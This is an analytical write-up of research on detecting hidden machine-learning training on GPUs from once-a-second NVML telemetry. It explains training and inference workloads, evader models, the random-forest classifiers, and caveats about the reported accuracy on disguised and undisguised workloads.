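# Detecting hidden machine-learning training from on-chip telemetry: accuracy on disguised workloads

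## What a training monitor looks for and which readings it has

Telemetry is the stream of readings a chip reports about itself, such as its power draw, temperature and how much of its memory is in use. Data-center operators collect it to find faults and to plan for electricity and cooling. AI governance researchers also want to use it to detect whether a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, is training a model.

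Training means any computation that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference means running a finished model to get outputs, without changing its weights. GPUs also do other work, such as rendering film, simulating physics or mining cryptocurrency. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ask only whether a given GPU is training a model, so inference and all other work count as "no".

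Detecting training matters because several past and proposed rules apply specifically to it. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until the government rescinded it in January 2025, required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). A treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would restrict or ban training above certain thresholds and allow inference. A regulator could enforce such rules partly by keeping a register of chips and checking their locations, and people are developing ways to do both. But a chip's serial number and location don't show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

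An H100, one of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The best-tuned training runs reach 30 to 40% of peak, according to fleet measurements published by NVIDIA (2026). At 40%, 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 GPUs running for nine and a half months. The old reporting rule therefore concerned very large clusters, but telemetry comes from individual chips, so someone has to add it up.

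### What happens in a training step

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on a batch of tokens has three phases, while inference needs only the first, the forward pass. In this pass, the model computes a prediction for each next token, layer by layer, and the training program measures the error by comparing these predictions with the real text. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. The optimizer update then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

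Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so the number of operations is easy to estimate. A layer computes y = Wx, where x is its input, W is its table of weights and y is its output. For each token, the chip multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. A forward pass through a model with N weights therefore takes about 2N operations per token. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications of the same size in each layer, one to pass the error signal back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient for the layer's own weights. These add about 4N operations, so training takes about 6N per token. For a model with 7 billion weights, inference takes about 14 billion operations per token and training about 42 billion.

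This is a rule of thumb, and common training practices can raise or lower the total. It omits part of the computation for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, and that part grows with the length of the text. The optimizer update adds little, since it takes only a few operations per weight for a whole batch of tokens. To save memory, many large runs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them later, which can raise the total toward 8N. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, lowers the total to about 4N. The error signal still has to pass back through the frozen layers, but the chip no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights. The ratio of training to inference compute therefore falls from three to one to about two to one.

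Rahman and Tajdari argue that training uses three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens. They take the compute needed for the backward pass from a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues. Someone who wants to hide training can shift that energy around or train less, but cannot reduce it to the level of inference without dropping the step that updates the weights.

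The threefold difference in arithmetic is per token, and no GPU reading counts tokens. A GPU that trains on a thousand tokens does about the same arithmetic as one that runs inference on three thousand. Energy does not track arithmetic exactly, either. When a model writes an answer one token at a time, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token (though one fetch can serve many users), and the 2N figure leaves out that energy. A monitor therefore can't just wait for power to triple. There is some difference in practice, and Rahman and Tajdari cite POLCA, a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, in which inference drew less power than training. But the level of power alone is weak evidence, and much depends on how power and memory readings change over time.

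### What the phases do to power and memory

Large matrix multiplications in the forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy and power draw high. Memory fills during the forward pass with intermediate results, which the backward pass uses and then frees, while gradients take up some of the space. The optimizer update mostly reads and writes memory and does little arithmetic, so power tends to dip. When many GPUs share a run, they exchange gradients at every step, and a chip draws less power while it waits for the exchange. Training therefore tends to produce a regular pattern that repeats once per step.

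Language-model inference has two phases. The model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which is dense arithmetic and can look much like training. It then generates the answer token by token, and the chip spends most of its time reading data from memory. The rhythm of the chip's activity depends on when requests arrive and how long the answers are.

Operation counts are a poor guide to how long each part of training takes. A 2021 study cited by NVIDIA found that matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations in training BERT, an older language model, but only 61% of the running time. The remaining time goes to steps that add little to the 6N figure but still affect the power trace.

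Full training also needs more memory than inference. The weights of the 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and inference needs that plus some working space for the conversations in progress. A common recipe for full training adds 14 gigabytes of gradients, a more precise 28-gigabyte copy of the weights, and 56 gigabytes for the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight. The total is 112 gigabytes before any intermediate results, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold, so training even a model this small usually requires several GPUs. LoRA avoids most of the extra memory because it needs gradients and averages only for the small set of weights it adds.

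A monitor's readings lose much of this detail. Training software such as PyTorch usually keeps freed memory for the next step, so the reading for memory in use climbs at the start of a job and then stays flat, hiding the swings within each step. Readings taken once a second also can't separate the phases of a step that lasts less than a second or two, and small models often have steps that short.

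Reinforcement learning doesn't fit this definition neatly. A model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the weights change only afterward. A GPU that only generates answers is performing inference by the definition above, even though the training run can't proceed without it. Rahman and Tajdari sort their recorded training runs into supervised training, two ways of spreading training over several GPUs, LoRA fine-tuning, and disguised training, with no category for reinforcement learning.

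### The nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari collect their data through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), the standard software interface for reading telemetry from NVIDIA GPUs. System administrators see much of the same information in nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that displays memory, utilization, temperature, power and clock readings. The monitor takes nine readings from each GPU once a second. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides all nine without special configuration.

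| Reading | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | % | Share of the last sample period in which the GPU was running any program at all |
| Memory utilization | % | Share of that period in which the GPU was reading or writing its main memory |
| Memory used | MB | How much memory programs have taken up or reserved |
| Power draw | W | Electrical power going into the GPU and its associated circuitry |
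| Temperature | °C | Heat of the chip, which follows power with a delay |
| SM clock | MHz | Speed of the streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic |
| Memory clock | MHz | Speed of the memory |
| PCIe transmit | MB/s | Data leaving the GPU over PCIe, its link to the rest of the server |
| PCIe receive | MB/s | Data entering the GPU over the same link |

The two utilization readings are less informative than they appear. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* reference page defines the first as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) were executing. One kernel running throughout the sample period is enough for a reading of 100%, even if it uses only a small part of the chip. A monitor needs the power draw to distinguish a GPU that is working hard from one that is merely never idle. NVIDIA also says the sample period ranges from a sixth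 of a second to a full second, depending on the product. On a GPU with the shortest period, a monitor that polls once a second covers only a sixth of the elapsed time.

The list also has no reading for NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs in one server, which carries much of the gradient exchange in multi-GPU training. Each NVML query covers only one device, according to NVIDIA's *Device Queries* reference. A monitor with these nine readings therefore has to infer the exchange from side effects such as power draw. According to a reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *Question about nvmlDeviceGetPowerUsage and gpu power consumption*, the power reading includes the NVLink and PCIe circuits because both are part of the chip.

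None of the nine readings contains the model's weights, the training data, the program code or settings such as the learning rate. Rahman and Tajdari call the readings content-agnostic for this reason. This matters in practice because cloud customers have legal and commercial grounds to refuse an inspection of their work. Their other term, "privacy-preserving", needs some qualification, because the amount of memory in use gives a rough idea of a model's size, and the daily pattern of power draw gives some idea of how busy a service is. Finer physical measurements can reveal much more. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. One reading a second is far coarser than that, but a company might still reasonably want to know who stores its readings and for how long.

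### What "zero-overhead" means

A monitor could learn far more from a profiler, a tool that programmers use to see what each kernel does. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, for example, can count the operations and memory accesses of every kernel, which comes much closer to showing a backward pass directly. But profiling slows the workload, because the chip can record only a limited number of counters at once and the tool typically has to run the same kernel several times to collect them all. NVIDIA notes that the overhead is significant and that engineers therefore use such profiling to tune individual runs rather than to monitor production.

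WAVE, a method that Xu and colleagues presented in 2026, shows how much profiling can slow a job. It uses Nsight Compute to check whether a running model is at least as large, or at most as large, as its operator claims. Rahman and Tajdari put the slowdown at 1,200 to 5,300%, which would turn a one-hour job into one of 13 to 54 hours. That range applies to inference under a very detailed profiler. The method's published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, times inference with and without the profiler, once for a single timing counter and once for the full set of counters that WAVE requires.

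Other tools add much less overhead. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a tracing system for large training clusters and compares it with existing profilers over 1,000 training steps on 8 and on 32 GPUs. PyTorch's built-in profiler lengthened each step by 20 to 44% and eventually ran out of memory, whereas *ARGUS* stayed below 2% with all its data sources switched on. It keeps overhead low by working inside the job, where it traces kernels, samples the program's call stack and adds markers to the training code. Engineers debugging their own cluster will readily allow that. But a developer with something to hide controls the code the tool depends on, and an honest one may object to how much an outsider would see.

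A monitor can also use telemetry alone to estimate how efficiently a job runs, without access to the program. NVIDIA described one such method in December 2026, which uses the clock speed and the activity of the tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. In a test on 6,144 GPUs, the estimate was within one percentage point, on average, of the figure the training software reported. Tensor-core activity is not among the nine readings, but it would be a natural addition.

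Rahman and Tajdari use "zero-overhead" to mean that polling the nine readings does not measurably slow the monitored workload. The term doesn't cover the cost of storing the readings securely or building hardware to protect them. The volume of data is also small, at under 800,000 numbers per GPU per day, or a few megabytes. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their results are a lower bound on what monitoring can achieve, since a monitor with more information can always do at least as well. That seems right, provided the nine readings are genuine.

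### Who might be hiding training

Whether the readings are genuine depends on who is hiding the training, and Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. The first is a cloud tenant who rents GPU time and tries to pass training off as inference or non-AI work. The tenant chooses what software to run on the rented machines but does not control the host operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that divides a physical machine among customers) or the hardware. The cloud provider does the monitoring. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that providers keep records, verify them and sometimes enforce the rules, which assumes that providers can tell what their customers are doing.

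The tenant might also split a training run among several providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, a tactic called compute structuring. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that authorities could detect this. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the argument only works if each provider can recognize the piece of training on its own machines, because if a disguise fools the providers, there are no identified pieces to add up.

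A hardware operator owns or runs the machines, usually a whole data center, and hides training from an outside regulator. The operator controls the full software stack and decides what runs where and when. It could also switch off the polling or send invented numbers, but Rahman and Tajdari assume that a hardware-enabled mechanism, a security feature built into or attached to the chip, prevents both. Their detection figures apply to operators only if that assumption holds.

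They otherwise treat the two evaders alike, because both have to run the backward pass, and they report that disguises designed for one carry over reasonably well to the other. That is plausible for disguises that change the shape of the workload, since a GPU draws the same power for a given workload whoever owns it. The operator still has more ways to disguise training, because it can spread the work over thousands of chips and doesn't have to work around anyone else's scheduling.

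## How chip readings are turned into a verdict

No simple formula separates training from other work in the nine readings, so Rahman and Tajdari fit a classifier to telemetry they had recorded from jobs of known types. A classifier is a program that labels new readings using patterns in labeled examples. What the classifier can recognize depends heavily on which jobs they ran.

### The recorded jobs

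The corpus contains 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours of telemetry. Of these, 867 are training runs, and nearly half of those are disguised workloads, which Rahman and Tajdari altered to make their readings resemble inference or non-AI computing.

| Category | Runs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | 180 supervised, 72 data-parallel, 152 fully sharded, 42 LoRA |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
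| Inference | 352 | 264 language models, 49 image classification, 39 other (such as speech recognition and image generation) |
| Other work | 185 | 65 scientific computing, 36 cryptocurrency mining, 36 rendering or video, 34 idle, 14 miscellaneous |

In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the whole model and works on its own share of the data. Fully sharded training also divides the weights among the GPUs, so it can handle larger models. The ones used here have 7 to 70 billion weights. The supervised jobs are mostly small and include ResNet, an image-recognition network, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The largest model in the inference runs has 671 billion weights.

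The runs used nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-center chip with 192. Each run used one to eight GPUs in a single server. Proposed rules generally don't cover consumer chips, but Rahman and Tajdari included three to test whether a classifier still works on a different kind of hardware. They report 162 distinct workloads in the text but 149 in a table, so it is safer to count runs.

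Dividing the GPU-hours by the number of runs gives an average of five minutes per run, long enough to record many steps of a small model. But a real run of a large model lasts weeks, with pauses to save the model, test it and recover from crashed machines. Rahman and Tajdari also list workloads the corpus lacks, including data processing and inference servers that handle many users at once. The lack of inference servers is probably the more serious gap, because commercial chatbots run on them and their load follows real traffic.

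### Cutting the recordings into windows

The runs differ in length, and a monitor can't wait for a job to finish before reaching a verdict. Rahman and Tajdari therefore cut each recording into windows, short stretches of readings that the classifier labels one at a time. They tried lengths from 5 seconds to 2 minutes and used 30 seconds for their main results. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so consecutive windows share half their readings. A five-minute recording yields 19 windows, and the whole corpus yields 26,496.

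*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes an earlier public contest with a similar design, based on 3,430 labeled deep-learning jobs from a working supercomputer. Each window lasts about 60 seconds and records seven sensor values roughly nine times a second. Contestants could use windows from the start, the middle or a random point of each job. The choice matters because a job often spends its first minute loading data before settling into its usual pattern.

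The same problem affects the labels. Rahman and Tajdari label whole runs, so a window from the start of a training run counts as training even if the program is still loading its data. Kimpson (2026) uses a stricter definition in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which measures the electric current going into a GPU. That paper counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer update, and leaves windows with part of an update out of the detection rates. This makes the labels cleaner but requires knowing exactly when each update happened.

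### What the features measure

A 30-second window of nine readings contains 270 numbers. These raw numbers would be poor input for this kind of classifier because two windows from the same job can start at different points in its cycle. The seventh power reading might fall on a peak in one window and in a dip in the next. Rahman and Tajdari therefore compute 166 summary figures, called features, that depend much less on where the window starts.

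| Group | Number | What the features describe |
|---|---|---|
| Level and spread | 117 | Thirteen statistics for each of the nine readings, such as the mean, minimum, maximum, percentiles and standard deviation |
| Autocorrelation | 15 | How closely utilization, memory use and power resemble themselves 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds later |
| Periodicity, memory growth, cross-signal ratios and idle time | 34 in all | The strongest cycle in the power trace; how fast memory use rises and when it levels off; power relative to utilization; the share of time spent idle |

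A few features in the last row, including the time until memory use levels off, were added because earlier versions of the classifier missed certain disguises.

The 117 statistics of level and spread make up 70% of the features. They ignore the order of the readings, so shuffling the thirty power readings in a window would leave them unchanged, but they can still reveal a lot about a job. *Minos* (2026), a study of power management in GPU clusters, compares two jobs on an AMD chip. A language model running inference repeatedly exceeded the chip's rated power throughout the run, while a scientific simulation called LSMS stayed near idle most of the time, with occasional bursts far above the rated power. An average would hide this difference, so *Minos* sorts jobs by how often and how far they exceed the rated power. Percentiles and similar statistics capture the same kind of information.

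Rhythm is another matter, as a small invented example shows. Suppose three GPUs each report their power once a second for ten seconds.

| Workload | Power readings (W) | Mean (W) | Coefficient of variation | Autocorrelation at 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 650, 650, 650, 650, 400, 650, 650, 650, 650, 400 | 600 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Steady | 610, 595, 600, 605, 590, 605, 610, 585, 600, 600 | 600 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
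| Irregular | 650, 400, 650, 650, 400, 650, 650, 650, 650, 650 | 600 | 0.17 | −0.25 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the periodic workload, eight readings are 50 watts above the mean and two are 200 watts below it. The squared differences are 2,500 and 40,000, which average 10,000 over the ten readings. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 100 watts, and dividing it by the mean of 600 watts gives a coefficient of variation of 0.17. The steady workload has a standard deviation of less than 8 watts.

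Autocorrelation compares a signal with a delayed copy of itself. For a five-second delay, the calculation multiplies each reading's difference from the mean by that of the reading five seconds later, then divides the average product by the average squared difference. The periodic workload has five such pairs. Four of them give 50 × 50 = 2,500, and the pair of dips gives (−200) × (−200) = 40,000. The average product is 10,000, the same as the average squared difference, so the autocorrelation is 1 and the signal repeats perfectly. In the steady workload, the products are 50, −50 and three zeros, so the autocorrelation is 0.

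The mean is the same for all three workloads. The coefficient of variation identifies the steady one but can't tell the other two apart, because they contain the same ten numbers in a different order. Only the autocorrelation separates regular dips, like those a training step might cause, from scattered ones, like those an inference server might show between requests.

Autocorrelation at a few fixed delays can miss cycles of other lengths. A job that repeats every seven seconds might score poorly at delays of both five and ten seconds. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also apply a Fourier transform, which breaks the power trace into cycles of different lengths and shows which is strongest. In a 30-second window with one reading a second, it can reliably find cycles of about 2 to 15 seconds. Shorter cycles fall between readings, and longer ones don't repeat within the window.

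*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a workshop paper on single-GPU jobs, provides independent evidence that rhythm is informative. Its verifier uses features from windows of power readings, and its only examples are training runs of Llama, a family of language models. Training runs of Qwen, a different family, were close to those examples, and inference was farther away. But training of ResNet-50, an image network, was also farther away, and the older language model BERT was near the boundary. The rhythm therefore seems specific to one type of model rather than to training in general. A detector for all training needs a more varied set of examples, such as the one Rahman and Tajdari collected.

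Their own results leave some doubt about how much rhythm contributes. A 5-second window has only five readings of each signal, so no two are five or more seconds apart, and the window is too short to show a cycle longer than a couple of seconds. Accuracy is still 98.15% with 5-second windows, compared with 98.21% with 30-second windows. Much of the overall accuracy must therefore come from simpler features, such as levels, spread and changes from one second to the next. Rhythm may matter more for the hard cases, but an average over the whole corpus can easily hide that.

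### From features to a label

The classifier that did best in testing is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single feature, such as whether the coefficient of variation of power exceeds 0.1. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to a label. To build a tree, a program tries features and cut-off values on the labeled windows and keeps the question that best separates the categories. It then does the same within each of the two resulting groups, and so on.

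A single tree built this way can fit its examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones, because its last tests may separate just a few windows using accidental details of those recordings. A forest reduces this problem by combining many trees that make different mistakes. Each tree gets its own random sample of the windows, and each test uses a feature chosen from about a dozen picked at random. Rahman and Tajdari use 400 trees and do not limit how many tests can follow one another. They also give more weight to examples from the smaller categories, since examples of training workloads would otherwise dominate.

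The forest averages its trees' results into a probability. Whoever runs the monitor sets how high that probability must be for a window to count as training.

### Why there are two forests

Rahman and Tajdari's design for actual use runs two forests in sequence. The first classifies whether a window shows AI work. If it does, the second classifies that work as training or inference.

A single forest with three categories could label a window "something else" even when it was probably AI work. Suppose the forest gave a window a 35% chance of being training, 25% of being inference and 40% of being something else. "Something else" would be the most probable label, even though the total chance of AI work was 60%. Using two forests avoids this error because uncertainty about which kind of AI work a window shows doesn't affect whether it is classified as AI work.

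The two forests also use different features. The AI-or-not forest gets all 166, because absolute levels of power and memory help it recognize AI work. Rahman and Tajdari also mention sustained tensor-core use. The telemetry has no reading for this, so the forest can detect it only through its effect on power and other signals.

Rahman and Tajdari remove absolute levels from the training-or-inference forest's inputs. They drop the means, percentiles, minimums, maximums and ranges of power, memory and clock speed, and keep features that describe the shape and rhythm of the signals. They do this because levels depend on the hardware and the model, and because an evader can imitate levels comparatively easily. For example, a laptop chip training at full power can draw less than a B200 running inference. A forest that relied on watts could learn to identify the particular chips and models in the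 corpus, and fail on new ones.

This choice fits poorly with Rahman and Tajdari's argument that the extra energy used by the backward pass will always reveal training. Over a window of fixed length, energy is proportional to mean power, so it is also a level. If the training-or-inference forest uses only shape and rhythm, as they describe it, the extra energy can affect its verdict only indirectly, through the pattern that the backward pass leaves in the readings.

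In the two-forest design, training that the AI-or-not forest mistakes for a physics simulation never reaches the forest that could recognize it. Kimpson gives the rule as a formula for a similar classifier, in which a window's training score is the probability from the training-or-inference forest if the window has passed as AI work, and zero if it hasn't. The AI-or-not forest is also the one that still relies on levels.

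A classifier may not need levels at all. Kimpson builds on the classifier in Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), which also uses two forests in this order but works from a GPU's supply current. None of its 30 features, most of which describe frequencies, depends on the signal's absolute strength. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only one GPU, though, so their study doesn't show whether using such features makes a classifier carry over better between chips.

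### Four classifiers compared

Rahman and Tajdari compared the random forest with three other common methods. The accuracy figures are for runs not used to fit the classifier and cover the whole corpus, including its disguised runs.

| Classifier | How it reaches a label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Averages many trees built independently | 98.2% |
| XGBoost | Adds up trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones | 98.1% |
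| Support vector machine | Compares a window with the labeled examples nearest the boundary between categories | 96.2% |
| Logistic regression | Adds up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight | 89.8% |

The random forest and XGBoost differ by 0.07 percentage points before rounding. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.8 points, so the two are effectively tied. The support vector machine works in a very different way and comes within about two points of them, so the result doesn't depend on one particular algorithm. It may still depend on the corpus, which is the same for all four.

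Logistic regression makes nearly six times as many errors as the random forest. Rahman and Tajdari take this as confirmation that combinations of features matter. Logistic regression gives a swing in power the same weight whether memory use is growing or flat, whereas a tree can treat the two cases differently. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison can't establish it, because logistic regression also does poorly when a single feature points to training only in the middle of its range. For example, very low power suggests an idle chip, and very high, steady power might come from mining. A tree can pick out the middle range with two tests on that feature alone.

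These comparisons appear to use a single forest with all 166 features, since Rahman and Tajdari describe the results in terms of the full feature set. The two-forest version may therefore not achieve exactly 98.2%.

### Why a single fixed rule fails

This analysis is needed because no single simple measurement can identify training. A natural one to try is arithmetic intensity, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) defines as the number of arithmetic operations a job performs per byte of memory it accesses. A chip also has a critical intensity, equal to its peak operations per second divided by the bytes it can move per second. A job below that value leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data part of the time, while a job above it is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations and move about 3.35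 × 10^12 bytes per second, so its critical intensity is roughly 300 operations per byte.

*All About Rooflines*, a guide to the performance of AI chips, uses the simple example of a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. With N numbers in each list and 2 bytes per number, the chip reads 4N bytes and performs about 2N operations. The intensity is therefore about half an operation per byte, and the chip could perform far more operations in the time it takes to read each byte.

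The same reasoning applies to a language model, where the chip performs two operations per token with each 2-byte weight. If the chip fetches a weight and uses it for one token, the intensity is about 1. If it uses the weight for 2,000 tokens at once, the intensity is about 2,000, ignoring the other data it has to move. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so its intensity is usually well above the critical value. When the chip generates an answer for one user, one token at a time, the intensity is far below it.

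But inference also includes prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt at once. Prefill therefore has a high intensity too, and Patel and Singh class it as limited by arithmetic. Serving many users at once also raises the intensity of generating answers, but only for the part of the work in which users share the weights. The chip still has to read each conversation's stored record of earlier tokens separately.

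Rahman and Tajdari tested the idea on an H100 NVL with 286 configurations that involved no training. Of these, 101 (35%) fell within the range of arithmetic intensity they had found for training. Some image networks entered the range when they processed more images at a time. Prefill at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly. By contrast, generating text token by token stayed limited by memory. They also removed the backward pass and optimizer update from a training program, which left a job that closely resembles training but never changes a weight.

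Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose difficult cases, and 115 of the 286 configurations were prefill, so the 35% does not estimate how many false alarms a data center would see. The language models were versions of GPT-2, and the training used for comparison ran in 32-bit arithmetic, whereas large models today mostly train at lower precision. The test does show that no fixed range of arithmetic intensity can accept all of this training and exclude all of the other work. A real monitor would be in a worse position, because NVML does not report arithmetic intensity, and mean power and mean utilization are only rough substitutes.

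Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a monitor has to look at how readings change over time. That helps, but prefill can mislead classifiers that do this too. Kimpson applied two forests published by Gargiulo and Kulp to electrical current measurements from a small language model. One forest had been fitted only to ordinary workloads, and it labeled 2.4% of the prefill windows as training. The other had also been fitted to disguised training, and it labeled all of the prefill windows as training. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples had all been prefill-style computations, but they came from much larger models, with the current sampled about fifty times as often. Kimpson fitted a third forest to examples that included this prefill workload, and it labeled 4% of the workload's windows as training.

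## How accurate the verdict is on undisguised workloads

As their main result, Rahman and Tajdari report that their random forest correctly labels 98.21% of 30-second windows as training or not training. It mislabeled about 474 of the 26,496 test windows. For comparison, a monitor that always output "training" would be right for about 62% of the runs.

An accuracy figure counts both missed training and other work mistaken for training. It helps to separate these errors because a regulator may care much more about the first and a cloud provider about the second.

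| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows with the correct label | 98.21% |
| Recall, or detection rate | Share of training windows that the monitor labels as training | 98.90% |
| Specificity | Share of other windows that the monitor labels as other work | 96.94% |
| False-positive rate | Share of other windows that the monitor wrongly labels as training (100% minus specificity) | 3.06% |
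| Precision | Share of windows labeled as training that really are training | 97.39% |

Suppose a monitor classifies 1,000 windows of training and 1,000 windows of other work. At these rates, it correctly labels 989 of the training windows and wrongly labels about 31 of the others as training. Its precision is therefore 97.0%, since 989 of the roughly 1,020 windows it labels as training are correct.

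Precision, unlike recall and the false-positive rate, depends on the mix of jobs. With only 100 training windows among the same 1,000 others, the monitor would detect 99 and raise 31 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 76%. The published precision of 97.39% comes from a corpus of mostly training runs. The same monitor would have lower precision in a cloud that mainly serves chatbots.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The recall, false-positive rate and precision imply that about 54% of the windows show training, which would make the accuracy 98.0%. The difference from the published accuracy is small compared with the stated uncertainty of 0.84 points, and could come from averaging each figure separately over several rounds of testing. All the figures also depend on the forest's probability threshold. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator would want a low threshold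 to catch every training run, while a cloud provider would want a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

### Keeping test runs out of the examples

A fair test of the classifier uses recordings it was not fitted to. Rahman and Tajdari divide the runs into five groups, fit the forest to four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. They keep all windows from one run in the same group.

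This last rule matters a lot because consecutive windows share half their readings. If someone assigned single windows to the groups at random, each of a test window's two neighbors would have an 80% chance of being among the examples, so about 96% of test windows would overlap with at least one example.

Even when windows don't overlap, a forest can label them correctly by recognizing the run they came from. Memory use, for instance, often stays flat for most of a run. If one training run used 23,417 MB, a forest could learn to associate that number with training and label all the other windows from that run correctly, but it might still fail on the next training job.

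Keeping each run whole still allows runs of the same workload to appear in both the test set and the examples. The corpus has 1,404 runs of at most 162 distinct workloads, or roughly nine runs per workload. A test run will therefore often have other runs of the same program among the examples, sometimes on a different GPU.

### What the 98.2% covers

The 98.21% accuracy was measured partly on disguised training runs, although Rahman and Tajdari introduce it as a baseline without disguised workloads, from before they taught the classifier about disguises. The test covers all 1,396 runs with at least five readings. The corpus has only 983 undisguised runs, so at least 413 of the tested runs, about 30%, must be disguised training. This is consistent with their abstract, which describes the figure as accuracy "across the whole corpus".

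The 98.21% is therefore an average over ordinary and disguised workloads. The five groups keep each run's data together but can separate runs with the same type of disguise, so most disguised test runs probably had others of the same type in the training data. The figure applies to a monitor already trained on the types of disguise it will encounter.

The 98.2% figure is easy to misread. Gargiulo and Kulp cite it as the average accuracy on types of disguise that were new to the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari report 95.2% for that test, or 92.2% if it includes evaders who know the classifier's internals.

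The 3.06% false-positive rate comes entirely from ordinary inference and non-AI work. Disguises can't contribute to it directly, because every disguised run is training and an error on one counts as missed training. That rate is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results, that a classifier fitted to data from all nine GPU models is 100% accurate on new runs of undisguised work. If that result applied to the same classifier and the same windows, there would be no false positives.

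At least two explanations could reconcile the results. The 100% may refer to whole runs, where a few misclassified windows would not change the verdict. Or it may come from a classifier fitted only to ordinary work. The false positives would then arise when a classifier is also fitted to disguised training, because some real inference will resemble training runs that look like inference. It is unclear from the paper which explanation is right, so the 100% is a poor guide to how often a monitor prepared for disguises would wrongly flag an honest customer.

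### The cleaner baseline

A better estimate of accuracy on undisguised workloads is 97.6%. Using only undisguised runs, Rahman and Tajdari left out one workload at a time, fitted the classifier to the others, and tested it on the one left out. This is closer to real monitoring, because customers constantly run programs that nobody has recorded before.

The three tests on ordinary work differ in what is new to the classifier:

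| What is new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The run | 100% |
| The GPU model | 100% on eight models, slightly less on the ninth |
| The workload | 97.6% on average |

Workloads from a new program are evidently harder to classify than workloads on a new chip. Gargiulo and Kulp get a similar result from a GPU's supply current, with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in the training examples.

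The 97.6% is an average over about 90 workloads, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The classifier might mislabel a few windows of every workload, which would be easy to tolerate. Or it might get nearly all workloads right and two of them completely wrong. A company that mainly ran one of those two would trigger constant false alarms if the workload wasn't training, or could train a model undetected if it was. The average also doesn't separate missed training from false alarms.

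### Shorter and longer windows

Rahman and Tajdari repeated the whole-corpus test with windows of nine lengths. Accuracy was 98.15% at 5 seconds and 98.81% at 10 seconds, and it stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% from 15 seconds to 2 minutes. Accuracy with the 30-second windows used for the headline figure is near the bottom of that range, but the differences are about the same size as the uncertainty. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a monitor could raise an alert within 15 seconds without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

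That is probably right for jobs like the recorded ones, many of which train small models with short steps. It is less certain for large training runs. If a single step takes 20 seconds, a 5-second window may contain only part of the forward or backward pass, with no optimizer update and no repeating pattern. An average taken mostly over jobs with shorter steps would barely show this problem.

### GPUs that are new to the classifier

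Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the classifier carries over to new hardware by training it on eight GPU models and testing it on the ninth, leaving out each model in turn. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models. The exception was the B200, for which accuracy is reported as 99.4% in the text and 99.80% in the table.

The classifier was often more accurate when fitted on examples from other chips than on examples from the same chip. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted and tested it on runs from the RTX 4050, the laptop GPU, accuracy was 95.14%. Accuracy on the RTX 4050 rose to 100% when they fitted the classifier only on runs from the eight other GPU models. The larger and more varied set of examples apparently mattered more than matching hardware.

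Accuracy is much lower when all the examples come from one GPU model and the test uses another. It still exceeds 90% between data-center GPUs, but it is often below 50%, worse than chance, when the examples come from a single consumer GPU and the test uses a data-center GPU.

A likely cause is that the forest relies on absolute levels. Any cut-off for memory use that it learns on the laptop chip must be below 6 gigabytes, and almost every serious job on a B200 will exceed that. The two-forest design should be less affected, but the transfer results appear to come from a single forest.

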